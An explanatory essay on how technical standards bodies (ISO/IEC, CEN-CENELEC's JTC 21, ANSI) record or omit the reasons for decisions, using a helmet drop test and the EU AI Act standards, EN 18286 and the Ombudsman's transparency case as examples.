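# Recording the reasons for decisions in technical standards, so that they can be audited and challenged

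## How standards are decided and what an auditor needs to know

A technical standard is a document that sets out how to make, describe or test something, so that people who have never met can rely on the same result. Standards specify the size of shipping containers, the layout of a bank card and the impact a helmet must absorb. Most come from standards bodies, which are organisations, often private, that write technical specifications through committees of experts. The best known are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards bodies.

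Following a standard is voluntary in principle, but the law often makes it hard to avoid. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) obliges governments to use international standards as a basis for regulation. *International standards and the WTO TBT Agreement* (Wijkström and McDaniels, 2013) points out that governments keep some freedom over which standard they choose and how they use it. If a government's rule follows an international standard, the rule is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade, and a complaining country has to rebut that presumption. The EU has a stronger mechanism, the harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. Once the Commission has cited such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product that follows it meets the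 legal requirements the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity").

A committee's choice of test can therefore determine which products reach the market. A mandated test is one that a standard, or a law relying on it, requires a product to undergo or pass. The rationale for a mandated test consists of the alternatives, the evidence and the judgement that connected them. Someone who was not present for the decision may need that rationale years later for an audit or a challenge. An audit reconstructs how and why the committee decided, while a challenge is a formal attempt to change the decision through an appeal, a complaint or a court. Standards committees keep many documents, but very few are decision records, which state a decision together with its rationale, the objections and the people responsible.

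### One clause, from proposal to publication

The example here is an invented clause that requires a bicycle helmet to withstand a drop of 1.5 metres onto a steel anvil. At ISO, the clause would go through the process set out in the procedural rulebook, *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1*. The 2026 edition is the first to merge ISO's and IEC's procedures into one common set (ISO/IEC, 2026). The new rules took effect on 5 October 2026 (ISO, 2026), so older descriptions of the process are wrong in places. The table shows what happens to the clause at each of the six main stages.

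| Stage | Documents | Who receives them | Reasons they must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Proposal form, ballot result | Committee members; liaison organisations receive the form | Why the work is needed; why a member votes no |
| Working group | Working drafts, minutes | Registered experts; the parent committee sees the minutes | None for individual choices |
| Committee | Committee draft, compiled comments | Participating and observing national bodies | Action taken on each comment |
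| Enquiry | Enquiry draft, voting report | All national bodies | Technical grounds for a no vote; the secretariat's observations on each comment |
| Approval | Final draft, voting result | All national bodies | Technical grounds for a no vote |
| Publication | The standard | Anyone who buys it | None for individual requirements |

The Directives require the proposer to make a business case on a form that covers market relevance, the groups the standard would affect and the need to standardise each aspect. The proposer must explain why a helmet standard is needed, but nobody has to defend a specific figure such as 1.5 metres yet. Two-thirds of the participating members who vote must approve the proposal, and at least four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, must offer experts. Members must justify a no vote in writing for it to count, but they don't have to justify a yes vote.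 The secretariat may not judge the quality of a justification.

Experts usually work out the number in the working group, a small committee that drafts and debates the text. National bodies appoint most of these experts, but the experts act in a personal capacity. A helmet engineer, for example, formally represents neither the national body nor an employer. Only registered experts may take part, though the convenor can invite a guest to at most two meetings. The 2026 rules require every project to be assigned to a working group. ISO presented this to its committees as a gain in transparency because members can more easily see who is doing what, but the change doesn't give outsiders the same view.

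The draft then goes to the national bodies on the committee, which have eight to sixteen weeks to comment. (The chair may skip this stage if the experts already agree.) The committee must respond to every comment. It usually does so in a disposition of comments, a table that lists each comment, whether the committee accepted it, and why. The reasons are the weak part of the table. The Directives call for the *action taken* on each comment at this stage and the secretariat's *observations* at the next, and "Not accepted, outside the scope" would satisfy either requirement. The table has no row for a choice on which nobody commented.

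To move on, the chair must find consensus, which means general agreement without sustained opposition on important points, but not necessarily unanimity. Under the Directives, opposition is sustained only if it is raised at a minuted meeting and maintained by an important part of the interests concerned. An expert's objection to the 1.5 metres therefore doesn't count if the expert raises it only in private conversation. The committee's leadership decides case by case who counts as a concerned interest and whether the opposition qualifies. If it does not, the leadership notes it in the minutes and carries on. If it does, the leadership must try in good faith to resolve it, but may still carry on if that attempt fails.

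At the enquiry stage, every national body in ISO or IEC has twelve weeks to vote on the draft. Many also post it in their own countries for public comment. In the European equivalent, called public enquiry, people can comment on a draft European standard through national standards bodies. An ISO or IEC draft is approved if at least two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Within another twelve weeks, the secretariat sends the national bodies a report with the result, the chair's decision, the full text of the comments and its observations on each. This report is the most informative document in the process, but the rules make no provision for sharing it with others affected by a clause, such as cyclists or small laboratories.

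If the committee has made technical changes since the enquiry, a final six-week vote usually follows. No further technical change is possible at that point. ISO and IEC archive any comments that arrive with the votes and mark them "noted for future consideration".

### Why the published text gives no reasons

The finished standard specifies the drop height, the shape of the anvil and the pass mark, usually without explaining any of them. This is partly because a testing laboratory needs instructions that it can apply in only one way, and including the reasons for a requirement in its text encourages people to dispute it.

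The rulebook allows a committee to publish a Technical Report "to provide a rationale for specific requirements" in a related standard. But that report is a separate project, which needs its own committee decision, active experts, drafting stage and eight-week ballot. Volunteers who have just spent three years on the helmet standard have little reason to start another project to explain it, so few may do so.

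Experts also agree more easily when they do not have to agree on reasons. One may accept 1.5 metres because of injury data, another because existing products pass, and a third because a neighbouring standard uses the same figure. All three can vote for the number even though they could not all sign one explanation of it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called such compromises "incompletely theorized agreements" and defended them because they let people who disagree on principles get something done. The defence is sound, but these agreements leave the auditor without a shared explanation for the number.

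Informal deliberation makes this worse. This is discussion that shapes a decision but leaves no official record, such as side meetings, calls and private messages. Suppose a hospital study in the working group's files points towards a drop of 2 metres. A manufacturer's engineer remarks in a corridor that nothing in the company's cheaper range would pass at that height, and someone from a laboratory mentions on a call that its test tower only reaches 1.5 metres. At the next meeting the group settles on 1.5 metres in ten minutes. The minutes record the agreement and the file holds the study, but neither explains why the group chose that height. Anyone who opens the file ten years later will suppose that the study supports it. When the laboratory buys a taller tower, nobody who wasn't on the call will know that one of the reasons for the limit no longer applies.

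Some of the formal rules push discussion in this direction. While a draft is out for ballot or committee comment, the Directives forbid members to discuss it formally in official meetings or circulate positions on it through the official IT tools, presumably so that each country makes up its own mind. National bodies can still coordinate by telephone. Participants may not comment publicly on what others said in a meeting, and journalists may not attend.

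The secretary may record a committee meeting only if no participant objects, and anyone can ask for the recorder to be off while they speak. The recording is confidential, may be used only to help with the minutes or to clarify what someone said, and must be destroyed once the minutes are approved. Minutes are due within four weeks of the meeting and count as approved if nobody comments in the four weeks after that. An appeal must be made within eight weeks of the decision. So the rules allow the best evidence of what people said to be destroyed on the day the appeal window closes, or earlier if the secretary issues the minutes in less than four weeks.

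One argument for this privacy is that experts who expect to be quoted may stop conceding points or thinking aloud. The US Federal Reserve offers one of the few chances to measure how much privacy increases candour, because it began publishing transcripts of its meetings.

### What the rulebooks require

The ISO/IEC rules require the secretariat to post the decisions of a committee meeting within 48 hours and to keep every committee decision traceable through a resolution or a numbered document. An auditor can therefore usually establish *what* a committee decided and when.

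Contesting the decision is harder. Only national bodies can appeal, and they may do so on the grounds that a committee broke the rules, or that its action harms trade or a public interest such as safety, health or the environment. An appeal against a decision on a draft must also involve a question of principle, or content that could damage the reputation of ISO or IEC. A national body that simply thinks 1.5 metres is the wrong height would have to frame its objection as one of these. The appellant must supply full documentation, which is difficult if the reasons it is challenging were never written down. Work on the draft continues during the appeal, up to and including the final vote.

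In the United States, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) doesn't write standards. It accredits the organisations that do, and holds them to the *ANSI Essential Requirements*. ANSI (2026) confirmed in February that the 2025 edition remains in effect unchanged. The *Essential Requirements* go further than the ISO/IEC text on objections. The developer must try to resolve every objection that comes with comments on the proposal, and must tell each objector in writing how it dealt with the objection and why. If they cannot agree, the developer must tell the objector about the right to appeal and report the unresolved objection to the voting members, who can then change their votes. Appeals concern procedure, including whether a technical issue got a fair hearing.

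Developers must also keep records that show compliance, which for a current standard means keeping them for one complete standards cycle or until the standard is revised. That is long enough for ANSI's own audits but may be too short for a later investigator, because a product tested under the old edition may stay in use long after the developer can discard the records. The ANSI rules also require reasons only when somebody objects, so if every committee member overlooks the same problem, they don't require any reasons about it.

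The WTO's rules are the most general. WTO (2017), a compilation of decisions by its committee on technical barriers to trade, sets out six principles for developing international standards: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and the development dimension, which concerns the ability of poorer countries to take part. Transparency here means that interested parties can easily find out about planned work, work under way and final results, with enough time to send written comments. A code of practice annexed to the treaty sets a minimum of 60 days for comments, which standards bodies may shorten when safety, health or the environment is at urgent risk. The principles help to determine whether a standard counts as international, and so whether the treaty's presumption applies. Under them, a standards body should let people see the draft and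 take their views into account, but it need not record why it chose one test over another.

### The duty that public authorities carry

A public authority that picked the same drop height itself would, by contrast, have to give reasons. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, in *Part Six Institutional and Financial Provisions*, provides that "legal acts shall state the reasons on which they are based". They must also refer to any proposals or opinions that the treaties require. *The Duty to Give Reasons in the European Legal Area* (2016) treats reason-giving as a fundamental guarantee for citizens who face coercive public power. A court also cannot review a decision properly without knowing the grounds for it.

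In 1991 the Court of Justice ruled on a customs case involving the Technical University of Munich, which had imported an electron microscope and wanted relief from duty. The Commission had refused, on the advice of a group of experts, because it thought a European manufacturer made an equivalent instrument. The Court struck down the decision because the university had had no chance to put its case to the group and the Commission's reasons were inadequate. It also noted that nothing in the minutes of the experts' meeting showed that they had the necessary knowledge of the fields in which the university would use the microscope. An importer could thus get a judge to examine who sat on an expert group and what they knew, but a helmet maker has no comparable right against an ISO working group.

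In the US, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 similarly requires an agency that makes a rule after public comment to include "a concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose. The courts have since required much fuller statements. In 1983 the Supreme Court overturned a decision by the car safety regulator to drop its requirement for automatic seat belts or airbags. The regulator had concluded that automatic belts would not work as hoped, but it had given no reasons for rejecting the obvious alternative of requiring airbags alone. The Court held that an agency must show a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made.

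When an authority adopts a private standard, the duty to give reasons still formally applies, but it requires much less. The Commission gives reasons for its decision to cite a harmonised standard, typically that the standard meets the Commission's request. The reasons for the 1.5 metres in the standard stay with the committee, which is not an EU institution and has no duty under Article 296. Yet the Court of Justice held in 2016, in a dispute over crushed stone for a building in Ireland, that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law. In the United States, an agency that writes a private standard into a rule must still explain the rule and answer significant comments. But it can explain much of the rule by pointing to the standards body's consensus, and how closely anyone examines the basis for that consensus depends on who objects.

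The law also encourages authorities to rely on standards without asking for the reasons behind them. A 1995 US statute directs federal agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies, and an agency that uses something else must send a written explanation to the White House budget office. Similarly, under the WTO treaty, a government that follows an international standard gets a presumption in its favour, while one that departs from it should expect to justify itself. These rules make sense because needless national variations are expensive. But they also mean that when an authority relies on a standard, there is less need for anyone to explain why the standard is right.

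### Six questions

An outsider who wants to reconstruct a choice, and perhaps contest it, needs answers to six questions.

1. **What did the committee decide?** The answer should give the exact wording and values, with the date and the edition. Standards bodies do this well.
2. **Which alternatives did it consider?** Drafts and comment tables show the options that someone put in writing. An option that the group dropped in conversation leaves no trace.
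3. **On what evidence?** A list of studies is only half an answer. The auditor also needs to know which study bore on which choice, and where the group relied on judgement because it had no data.
4. **Who took part, and for whom?** A name and an appointing country are not enough when the expert's employer sells the product.
5. **Which objections did people make, and how did the committee answer them?** An answer means a reason that the objector could dispute. "Noted" is not one.
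6. **What would reopen the decision?** Under the new ISO/IEC rules every document carries a stability date, before which the committee must review it. The limit is five years for a first edition and up to twelve after each confirmation. That is a date in a calendar. A useful answer would name a fact, such as a new injury study, whose arrival should bring the committee back to the table.

A standard might require a developer to test, before release, whether an AI model can break into a simulated company network without human help. The decision includes details that a summary would leave out: how many attempts the model gets, how much computing time, whether its safety filters are on, and what result counts as a fail. The alternatives include a set of short hacking puzzles, which is cheaper to run, and a trial of how much the model helps human novices, which comes closer to some of the feared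 harms. The evidence would have to link success on the simulated network to success against real ones, and if that link is a guess, the committee should record it as a guess. Many of the people who know enough to design such a test work for companies that would have to pass it, so it matters more here than for bicycle helmets who took part and whom they worked for. One foreseeable objection is that a network with no defenders on duty makes every model look more dangerous than it is. A committee might respond by adding defenders, or by arguing that a safety test should err in that direction. A review date five years away would be close to useless, because a test in this field can go out of date within months. A better trigger for reopening the decision would be the first time that several models pass every run, because from then on the test can no longer tell them apart.

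## The European standards for high-risk AI

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications or help to run a power grid. Many of these duties are broad. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, for instance, but does not specify how to measure accuracy or what level is enough. Those answers are supposed to come from harmonised standards. (Developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have a separate code of practice.)

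Since 1985, EU legislators have set "essential requirements" for products and left private standards bodies to fill in the technical detail. For the AI Act, those bodies are CEN and CENELEC, two European organisations whose members are the national standards bodies. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21. Some of the committee's decisions are partly about people's rights, such as how often a hiring tool may wrongly reject applicants. In a letter of September 2025, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman wrote that CEN and CENELEC will have to make "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights.

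### How a private text becomes part of EU law

The Commission starts the process by issuing a standardisation request. It issued one for AI in 2023 and replaced it in 2025. CEN and CENELEC draft the standards. The Commission then assesses each finished standard against the request and the law and, if satisfied, adopts a decision citing it in the Official Journal. High-risk systems that follow the standard then benefit from a presumption of conformity, as the Commission noted in the request. Companies may show compliance in other ways, but this can be very difficult in practice.

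The Court of Justice explained why such a standard counts as EU law in *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14), the 2016 case about crushed stone. An Irish builder had sued its supplier, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice to interpret the European standard for the stone. The Court could do so only if the standard was EU law. It held that the standard was EU law, partly because the Commission controls the process by requesting the standard, subjecting the drafting to "detailed monitoring" and checking the final draft. The Commission has since tightened its procedures, and now cites harmonised standards in the part of the Official Journal reserved for legislation instead of among the notices.

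People should be able to read these standards if they are law. In 2018 two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for access to four harmonised standards, three of them on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In March 2024 the Court ruled against the Commission (C-588/21 P), finding an overriding public interest in disclosure because the standards form part of EU law.

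The Court did not decide whether the same interest covers the documents behind a standard. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, raised this with the Commission's president in April 2026, in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She listed agendas, minutes and lists of participants among the documents on which the Court had taken no position. An outsider therefore has a good claim to see what a committee decided, but has no settled right to see the reasons for the decision.

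### What JTC 21 writes down, and who can read it

According to the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), JTC 21's minutes are posted to an online platform after each meeting, with the names of those present. The platform also lists members with their contact details and the national body that appointed them. Only participants can see this information. Under CEN and CENELEC's internal rules, working documents "should not be made available outside the bodies cooperating" in the work.

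A code of conduct, which the chair presents at the start of every meeting, also says that participants who use information that is not in the official minutes may not reveal who supplied it, or that person's affiliation, without prior consent. This rule is meant to let people speak freely. It also means that an expert publicly explaining why a threshold changed cannot say that the proposal came from a company that sells the product, unless the minutes record this or the person who made the proposal agrees.

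CEN and CENELEC argue that they have told the public more about this committee than is customary. The committee has a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) coordinates the newsletter, which has about 500 subscribers. It is a good source on dates and procedure but gives few arguments, and each issue includes a reminder that ongoing projects are confidential.

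The Commission says that people who want more access can ask their national standards body to let them take part. Consumer groups and trade unions have done so, but taking part is expensive for anyone who only wants to read the minutes. The EU gives ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, an average of €1.37 million a year, and ETUC, which represents trade unions, €366,000, for their standards work in all fields. The Commission acknowledges that even with this money, such organisations struggle with the length of the process and the cost of taking part. Participants must also accept the confidentiality rules, so they cannot act as auditors who report to the public.

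It is also unclear who sits on the committee. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying, identified 143 members. It found that 55 per cent of them represented companies or consultancies and 9 per cent represented civil society (Euronews, 2025). The Commission replied that there were more than 200 registered experts and acknowledged that industry was in the majority. A year later, the Commission cited a survey by the committee's task group on inclusiveness, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half.

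Both counts could have been made honestly. The survey asked people to describe themselves, and some of those who chose "independent" may be consultants whom the campaigners had counted with business. Outsiders can't check this, because the survey results are on the internal platform. Even if CEN and CENELEC published the whole membership list, it wouldn't settle the matter, because it shows only each expert's national body, not whether their employer sells high-risk AI.

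### The Commission's review of the drafts

The Commission follows the work more closely than usual. Seven of its officials are registered as non-voting observers and attend plenary and working group meetings. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft harmonised standard for the AI Act. They used a checklist that CEN, CENELEC and the Commission had agreed for the outside consultants who normally assess such texts.

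The European Commission described the main criteria in its reply to the Ombudsman. A standard must be consistent with EU law and avoid interpreting it. It must be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. Its tests must be reproducible and suitable for showing objectively that a system meets the legal requirements. It should set requirements for products, not for a company's competence or resources.

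These are sensible checks on a text, but a test can pass most of them and still be a poor choice. For example, two laboratories might get identical error rates from a set of recorded voices that includes hardly any elderly speakers. A reviewer could cite the word "appropriate" to object, but none of the criteria the Commission described requires the committee to say which other tests it considered or why it preferred this one.

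The assessments themselves would also be worth reading to see how the reviewers applied the last criterion. The first AI Act standard to reach the end of the process covers quality management, and its enquiry draft has clauses headed "Resources" and "Competence". Such clauses are to be expected, because Article 17 of the Act requires providers to have a quality management system. The reviewers presumably made an exception or read the criterion loosely, but the Commission doesn't explain which in its reply. It also describes the review's findings only briefly, listing the main problems as the level of detail in the technical requirements, the way the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

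The Commission has, however, given its reasons for one choice. Adopting the existing international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, for Article 17 would have saved a lot of work. The Commission found it unsuitable because it deals with risks to the organisation, whereas the AI Act is concerned with risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. For example, a company that sells a biased hiring tool might record the danger of a lawsuit under ISO/IEC 42001, but under the Act it has to consider the applicants whom the tool wrongly rejects. The Commission also found that the management systems in ISO/IEC 42001 and Article 17 have different overall objectives.

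This is a good answer to the question about alternatives because it names the rejected option and gives a reason that a supporter of ISO/IEC 42001 could dispute. But it comes from the Commission rather than the committee, and the fullest versions are in replies to a campaign group and to the Ombudsman.

### The shortcut of October 2025

By the autumn of 2025 the standards were badly late, and the duties for high-risk systems were due to start applying in August 2026. On 30 September the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee the two organisations' standards programmes, postponed any new JTC 21 project that the Commission hadn't requested. At a joint meeting on 14–16 October they adopted what they called an exceptional package, which changed how experts would finish the drafts and what would happen to the public's comments.

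A working group normally drafts a standard together. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains that the boards asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of already active experts to finalise six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive each text "for information and final comments" before it went to public enquiry. The announcement does not require the drafting group to record why it chose one version over another.

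National members usually vote twice on a European standard, first at the enquiry and then in a formal vote on the final text. Under its ordinary rules, CEN can already skip the formal vote if the members approve the draft at enquiry and the committee accepts no technical changes. But the committee must first analyse every comment and decide what to do about it. The secretary enters the results in a "table of decisions", CEN's version of the disposition of comments. CEN also cannot skip the vote after a negative assessment of the draft's fitness as a harmonised standard, unless the committee resolves the problem.

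Under the October package, a positive enquiry could lead straight to publication. JTC 21 would address the comments in the next version, which it would start preparing immediately after publishing the first.

Suppose a disability organisation comments that an accuracy test for speech recognition leaves out people with speech impairments. Under the ordinary rules, the committee must accept or reject the comment before the test becomes final. Under the October rules, it can publish the test and consider the comment afterwards. If the Commission then cites the standard, companies get the presumption of conformity from a test even though a serious objection to it is unanswered. The disposition of comments no longer explains the published text. When the committee replies, it will be defending a test on which companies have already spent money, and an auditor won't be able to tell whether the reasons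 it gives are the ones it had when it published the test.

CEN and CENELEC defended the package as exceptional and temporary. They had consulted partner institutions and the organisations that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment. They argued that the drafting group would only speed up technical consolidation and that the enquiry would remain open to everyone. The Commission supported the measures and blamed much of the delay on a shortage of technical expertise. This defence has some merit. A late standard also causes problems, since companies may have to comply with a vague law without guidance. And if the committee skips the formal vote, it publishes the text that members approved, so nobody can change it afterwards.

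But an open enquiry only guarantees that people can send comments. The boards' defence includes no reason for making people wait until after publication for an answer. According to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), some of the committee's own experts had concerns about the package, and the chair prepared an implementation plan that took these concerns into account. The newsletter doesn't describe the concerns or how the plan met them, so there is little public record of this dispute about the committee's procedures.

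CEN and CENELEC's announcement didn't name the six drafts, but other documents show the progress of several standards that were running late. ETUC reported in December 2025 that experts in the risk management group had made more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of the text. The group finished its draft that month and sent it to the Commission, according to ETUC's February 2026 newsletter. The enquiry version, CEN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), is dated May.

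The cybersecurity draft needed a comprehensive rewrite after the Commission found that it did not yet meet the conditions for a harmonised standard. A Slovenian edition of the new draft, CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026), is dated July. A Slovenian edition of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the part on logging, transparency and human oversight, is also dated July. JTC 21 had hoped to send that part to enquiry in January. A fact sheet on Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists the risk management and trustworthiness drafts as still under development in 2026.

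The boards had wanted the standards to be available by the last quarter of 2026, but there is now less reason to hurry. An amending law that postpones the duties for high-risk systems entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). If members approve the remaining drafts at enquiry, JTC 21 will have a much better opportunity to answer the comments before it publishes the standards.

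### One standard from enquiry to the Official Journal

The quality management standard, EN 18286, progressed faster. The working group agreed on the text unanimously on 14 October 2025, the day the boards' meeting began. The draft entered enquiry on 30 October (CEN, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025), and the enquiry closed on 22 January 2026.

How easily the public could comment depended on the country. DIN, the German standards body, published the German edition on 20 February, a month after the European closing date. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) offered that edition from €149.80 and gave readers until 20 April to respond. Judging by those dates, their comments came too late to influence Germany's enquiry vote, though they could still have affected its position in a later vote. Price isn't always an obstacle, since 31 of CEN's members have online commenting platforms, according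 to CEN's report for 2025.

CEN's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026) shows that the vote for formal approval of EN 18286 closed on 11 June 2026. The standard therefore appears to have gone through both the enquiry and a later formal vote, and the committee did not use the October shortcut for it. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates its adoption to 12 July. By the end of that month, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) had announced its publication.

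The Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. It was the first harmonised standard for the AI Act to be cited there, and providers who implement it are now presumed to conform with Article 17 (Arthur Cox, *Horizon Scanner*, 2026).

The enquiry draft covered the "definition, implementation, maintenance and improvement" of a quality management system. The later description of the standard's scope omits "improvement" and adds that the standard is mainly for providers of high-risk systems. There may be a good legal reason for dropping the word, since Article 17 requires a system that ensures compliance, not one that keeps improving. Or a member may have objected to the cost. Someone who compares the two versions cannot tell why the word was dropped.

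The table applies the six questions to EN 18286.

| Question | What an outsider can find | What stays inside |
|---|---|---|
| What did the committee decide? | The published standard | Working drafts |
| Which alternatives did it consider? | ISO/IEC 42001, with the Commission's reasons for rejecting it | Options that experts proposed during drafting |
| On what evidence? | The standard's bibliography | Experts' contributions |
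| Who took part, and for whom? | Organisations that announce their own role | Names and appointing bodies; the membership list omits employers |
| Which objections did people make? | Objections that their authors publish themselves | Compiled comments and the table of decisions |
| What would reopen the decision? | The formal objection procedure in EU law | Any plans for the next version |

One answer in the right-hand column may be less protected than it looks. Under CEN's procedure, its management centre sends the enquiry's voting report and all the comments to a list of recipients that includes the Commission. It does the same after a formal vote, according to CEN's *Formal Vote*. The Commission should therefore have received the comments on EN 18286 directly, and the EU's law on public access to documents applies to documents an institution has received. A request for those comments would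 avoid any argument over whether the Commission holds them, but it would still face the other objections the Commission has raised to publishing such papers.

### The complaint about secrecy

On 12 May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the agendas and minutes of the working group that wrote EN 18286, and for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts. In July, before it had an answer, it complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission had failed to apply the principles of openness and accountability to rules that would become EU law. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, minutes and working documents, and to make consultants name their clients. The Commission already applies similar rules to its own expert groups.

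Anjinho opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September 2025, with 13 questions for the Commission. She was particularly interested in its earlier statement that it was "not responsible" for what the standards bodies produced or how, which she found hard to reconcile with the Court's rulings. In its February 2026 reply, the Commission accepted that it must monitor the process and check the result, but maintained that it has no power to interfere in the technical content as long as the standard meets the legal requirements.

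The complainant's access request had failed for a more basic reason. In August 2025 the Commission's digital department answered that it did not receive the agendas and minutes "directly", and that it neither held nor had access to documents showing experts' affiliations. But according to a footnote in the reply to the Ombudsman, five officials from the unit supervising the AI Act and a few colleagues elsewhere in the Commission could open JTC 21's folders. The Commission had said in January 2025 that minutes and membership lists were on that platform.

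The statements don't flatly contradict each other. The access law covers documents that an institution has drawn up or received and has in its possession, and being able to read a file on someone else's server may not amount to possession. The membership list also does omit employers. But if being able to read a document never counts as possessing it, the Commission can supervise a committee for years without acquiring any minutes that the public could request. Corporate Europe Observatory did not ask for an internal review, the next step towards a court, so whether such access amounts to possession remains unresolved.

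In January 2025 the Commission also cited privacy and copyright as reasons for secrecy, and these would apply even to documents it holds. Privacy is a fair reason to withhold a phone number, and perhaps the name of a junior engineer, but a weaker reason to withhold the employer of someone who is helping to write rules with legal force. A list could give employers without names.

Copyright is a more serious obstacle to publishing experts' written contributions in full. But under the rules of CEN and CENELEC, experts assign the exploitation rights in those contributions to the two bodies, which could presumably permit publication. Copyright also protects the wording of a document and not the facts in it, so a secretary could write a short account of the alternatives, the evidence and the objections without copying anybody's text.

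The national standards bodies sell standards, and sometimes drafts, and this income helps to pay for the work. The Commission argued that disclosing preparatory papers would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests, so it had to refuse access unless an overriding public interest required disclosure. It also said that, before adopting the complainant's proposal, someone would have to assess how publishing the committee's composition or papers would affect this business model. The worry is reasonable for late working drafts, because a company with a nearly final text might not buy the standard.

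The argument is much less convincing for minutes or a list of employers, which nobody can use to build a quality management system. It has some force for comment tables, which often quote the clauses they criticise, but a secretary could shorten the quotations. The standards bodies already face a larger threat to their sales, because the Commission has accepted since the ruling in *Public.Resource.Org* that it must disclose the cited standards themselves.

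In its best legal argument, the Commission pointed out that a draft has no legal effect and that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Commission cites it. When it replied to the Ombudsman, it had not yet cited any standard for the AI Act. It has since cited EN 18286, but it had also argued that minutes and contributions are not themselves part of EU law, and citing a standard does not change their status.

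This reading of the ruling is plausible, but there may still be a different public interest in the preparatory papers. The Court recognised such an interest for legislation in 2013, when it held that the Council of the EU could not hide which governments had proposed which amendments to a draft law. Nobody knows whether the Court would extend that reasoning to a standards committee, which is not a legislature.

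The Commission had a practical point about conflicts of interest. Its expert groups require members to declare that they have none, and applying that rule to JTC 21 would exclude the companies that build high-risk systems, along with much of the expertise. But the complainant had also asked for disclosure, which would exclude nobody, because an engineer can declare an employer's interest and still help draft the test.

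Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records that she found no maladministration. In her view, the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, its review of the finished standards was meaningful, and it was working to involve civil society more.

She nevertheless stressed the importance of transparency in designing measures that will play a key role in carrying out EU law. She encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to get standards bodies to open up their procedures, and suggested ways to do so. The published summary does not list these suggestions individually. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) followed two days later.

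The Ombudsman's suggestions do not bind the Commission, and a finding of no maladministration puts little pressure on it. However, the Commission could use a future standardisation request to ask CEN and CENELEC to publish a decision record with each standard. The existing request already obliges them to report every six months, including on how they have involved different interests. They could refuse a new request, but they would then be turning down the work that gives their standards legal force.

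### Who can challenge a cited standard

Once a harmonised standard is cited in the Official Journal, the main way to contest its content is an objection under Article 11 of Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's law on standardisation. A member state or the European Parliament can object that the standard does not entirely satisfy the legal requirements it aims to cover. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. A restriction can remove the presumption of conformity from one faulty clause and leave it in place for the rest.

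Nobody else can start this procedure. A rejected job applicant or a small AI company would have to persuade a government or the Parliament to act. Whoever objects must give the Commission a detailed explanation of what is wrong. A government can examine the standard and test a product, and its national standards body may have taken part in the committee's discussions. Members of the European Parliament don't have that advantage. If an accuracy test left out a group of people, they would have to work out for themselves whether the committee had overlooked the group or had a reason for leaving it out.

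Article 41 of the AI Act also allows the Commission to write rules itself, called "common specifications", if the standards are deficient. Article 296 of the EU treaty would then require it to state the reasons for these rules. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no current plans to adopt common specifications but would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory.

Changing Regulation 1025/2012 could improve the record more generally. The Commission published an evaluation of the regulation in June 2025. The European consumer organisation BEUC had argued in *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) that the regulation should reflect the status of harmonised standards as "part of EU law". Recognising this status would strengthen the case for access to the preparatory papers, but it wouldn't be enough to make committees record their reasons. For that, the regulation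 would need a specific duty to explain the choice of each test and to publish the answers to comments.

CEN is changing its own rules sooner. According to CEN's *Improving the EN Development Process*, from early 2027 a standard may go straight to publication after a positive enquiry if the committee has considered all the comments and agreed to make no technical changes. The October package allowed comments to be postponed to the next edition, whereas this change makes a faster route part of normal procedure without postponing them. Someone who objects to a test should at least get a decision on the objection before the test takes effect.

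## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

A general-purpose AI model can do many tasks, and other companies build products on it. The AI Act puts duties on the companies that provide such models, with extra duties where a model may pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm, for example through help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or a loss of human control over the model. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate these models and reduce the risks, but it does not specify which tests to run or who should run them.

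No harmonised standard covered these duties when they began to apply in August 2025, so the Act provided for a code of practice, a voluntary document that companies can sign and use to show that they comply. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) described the code as a possible "bridge" to a later standard. One of the code's three chapters, on safety and security, applies only to models with systemic risk.

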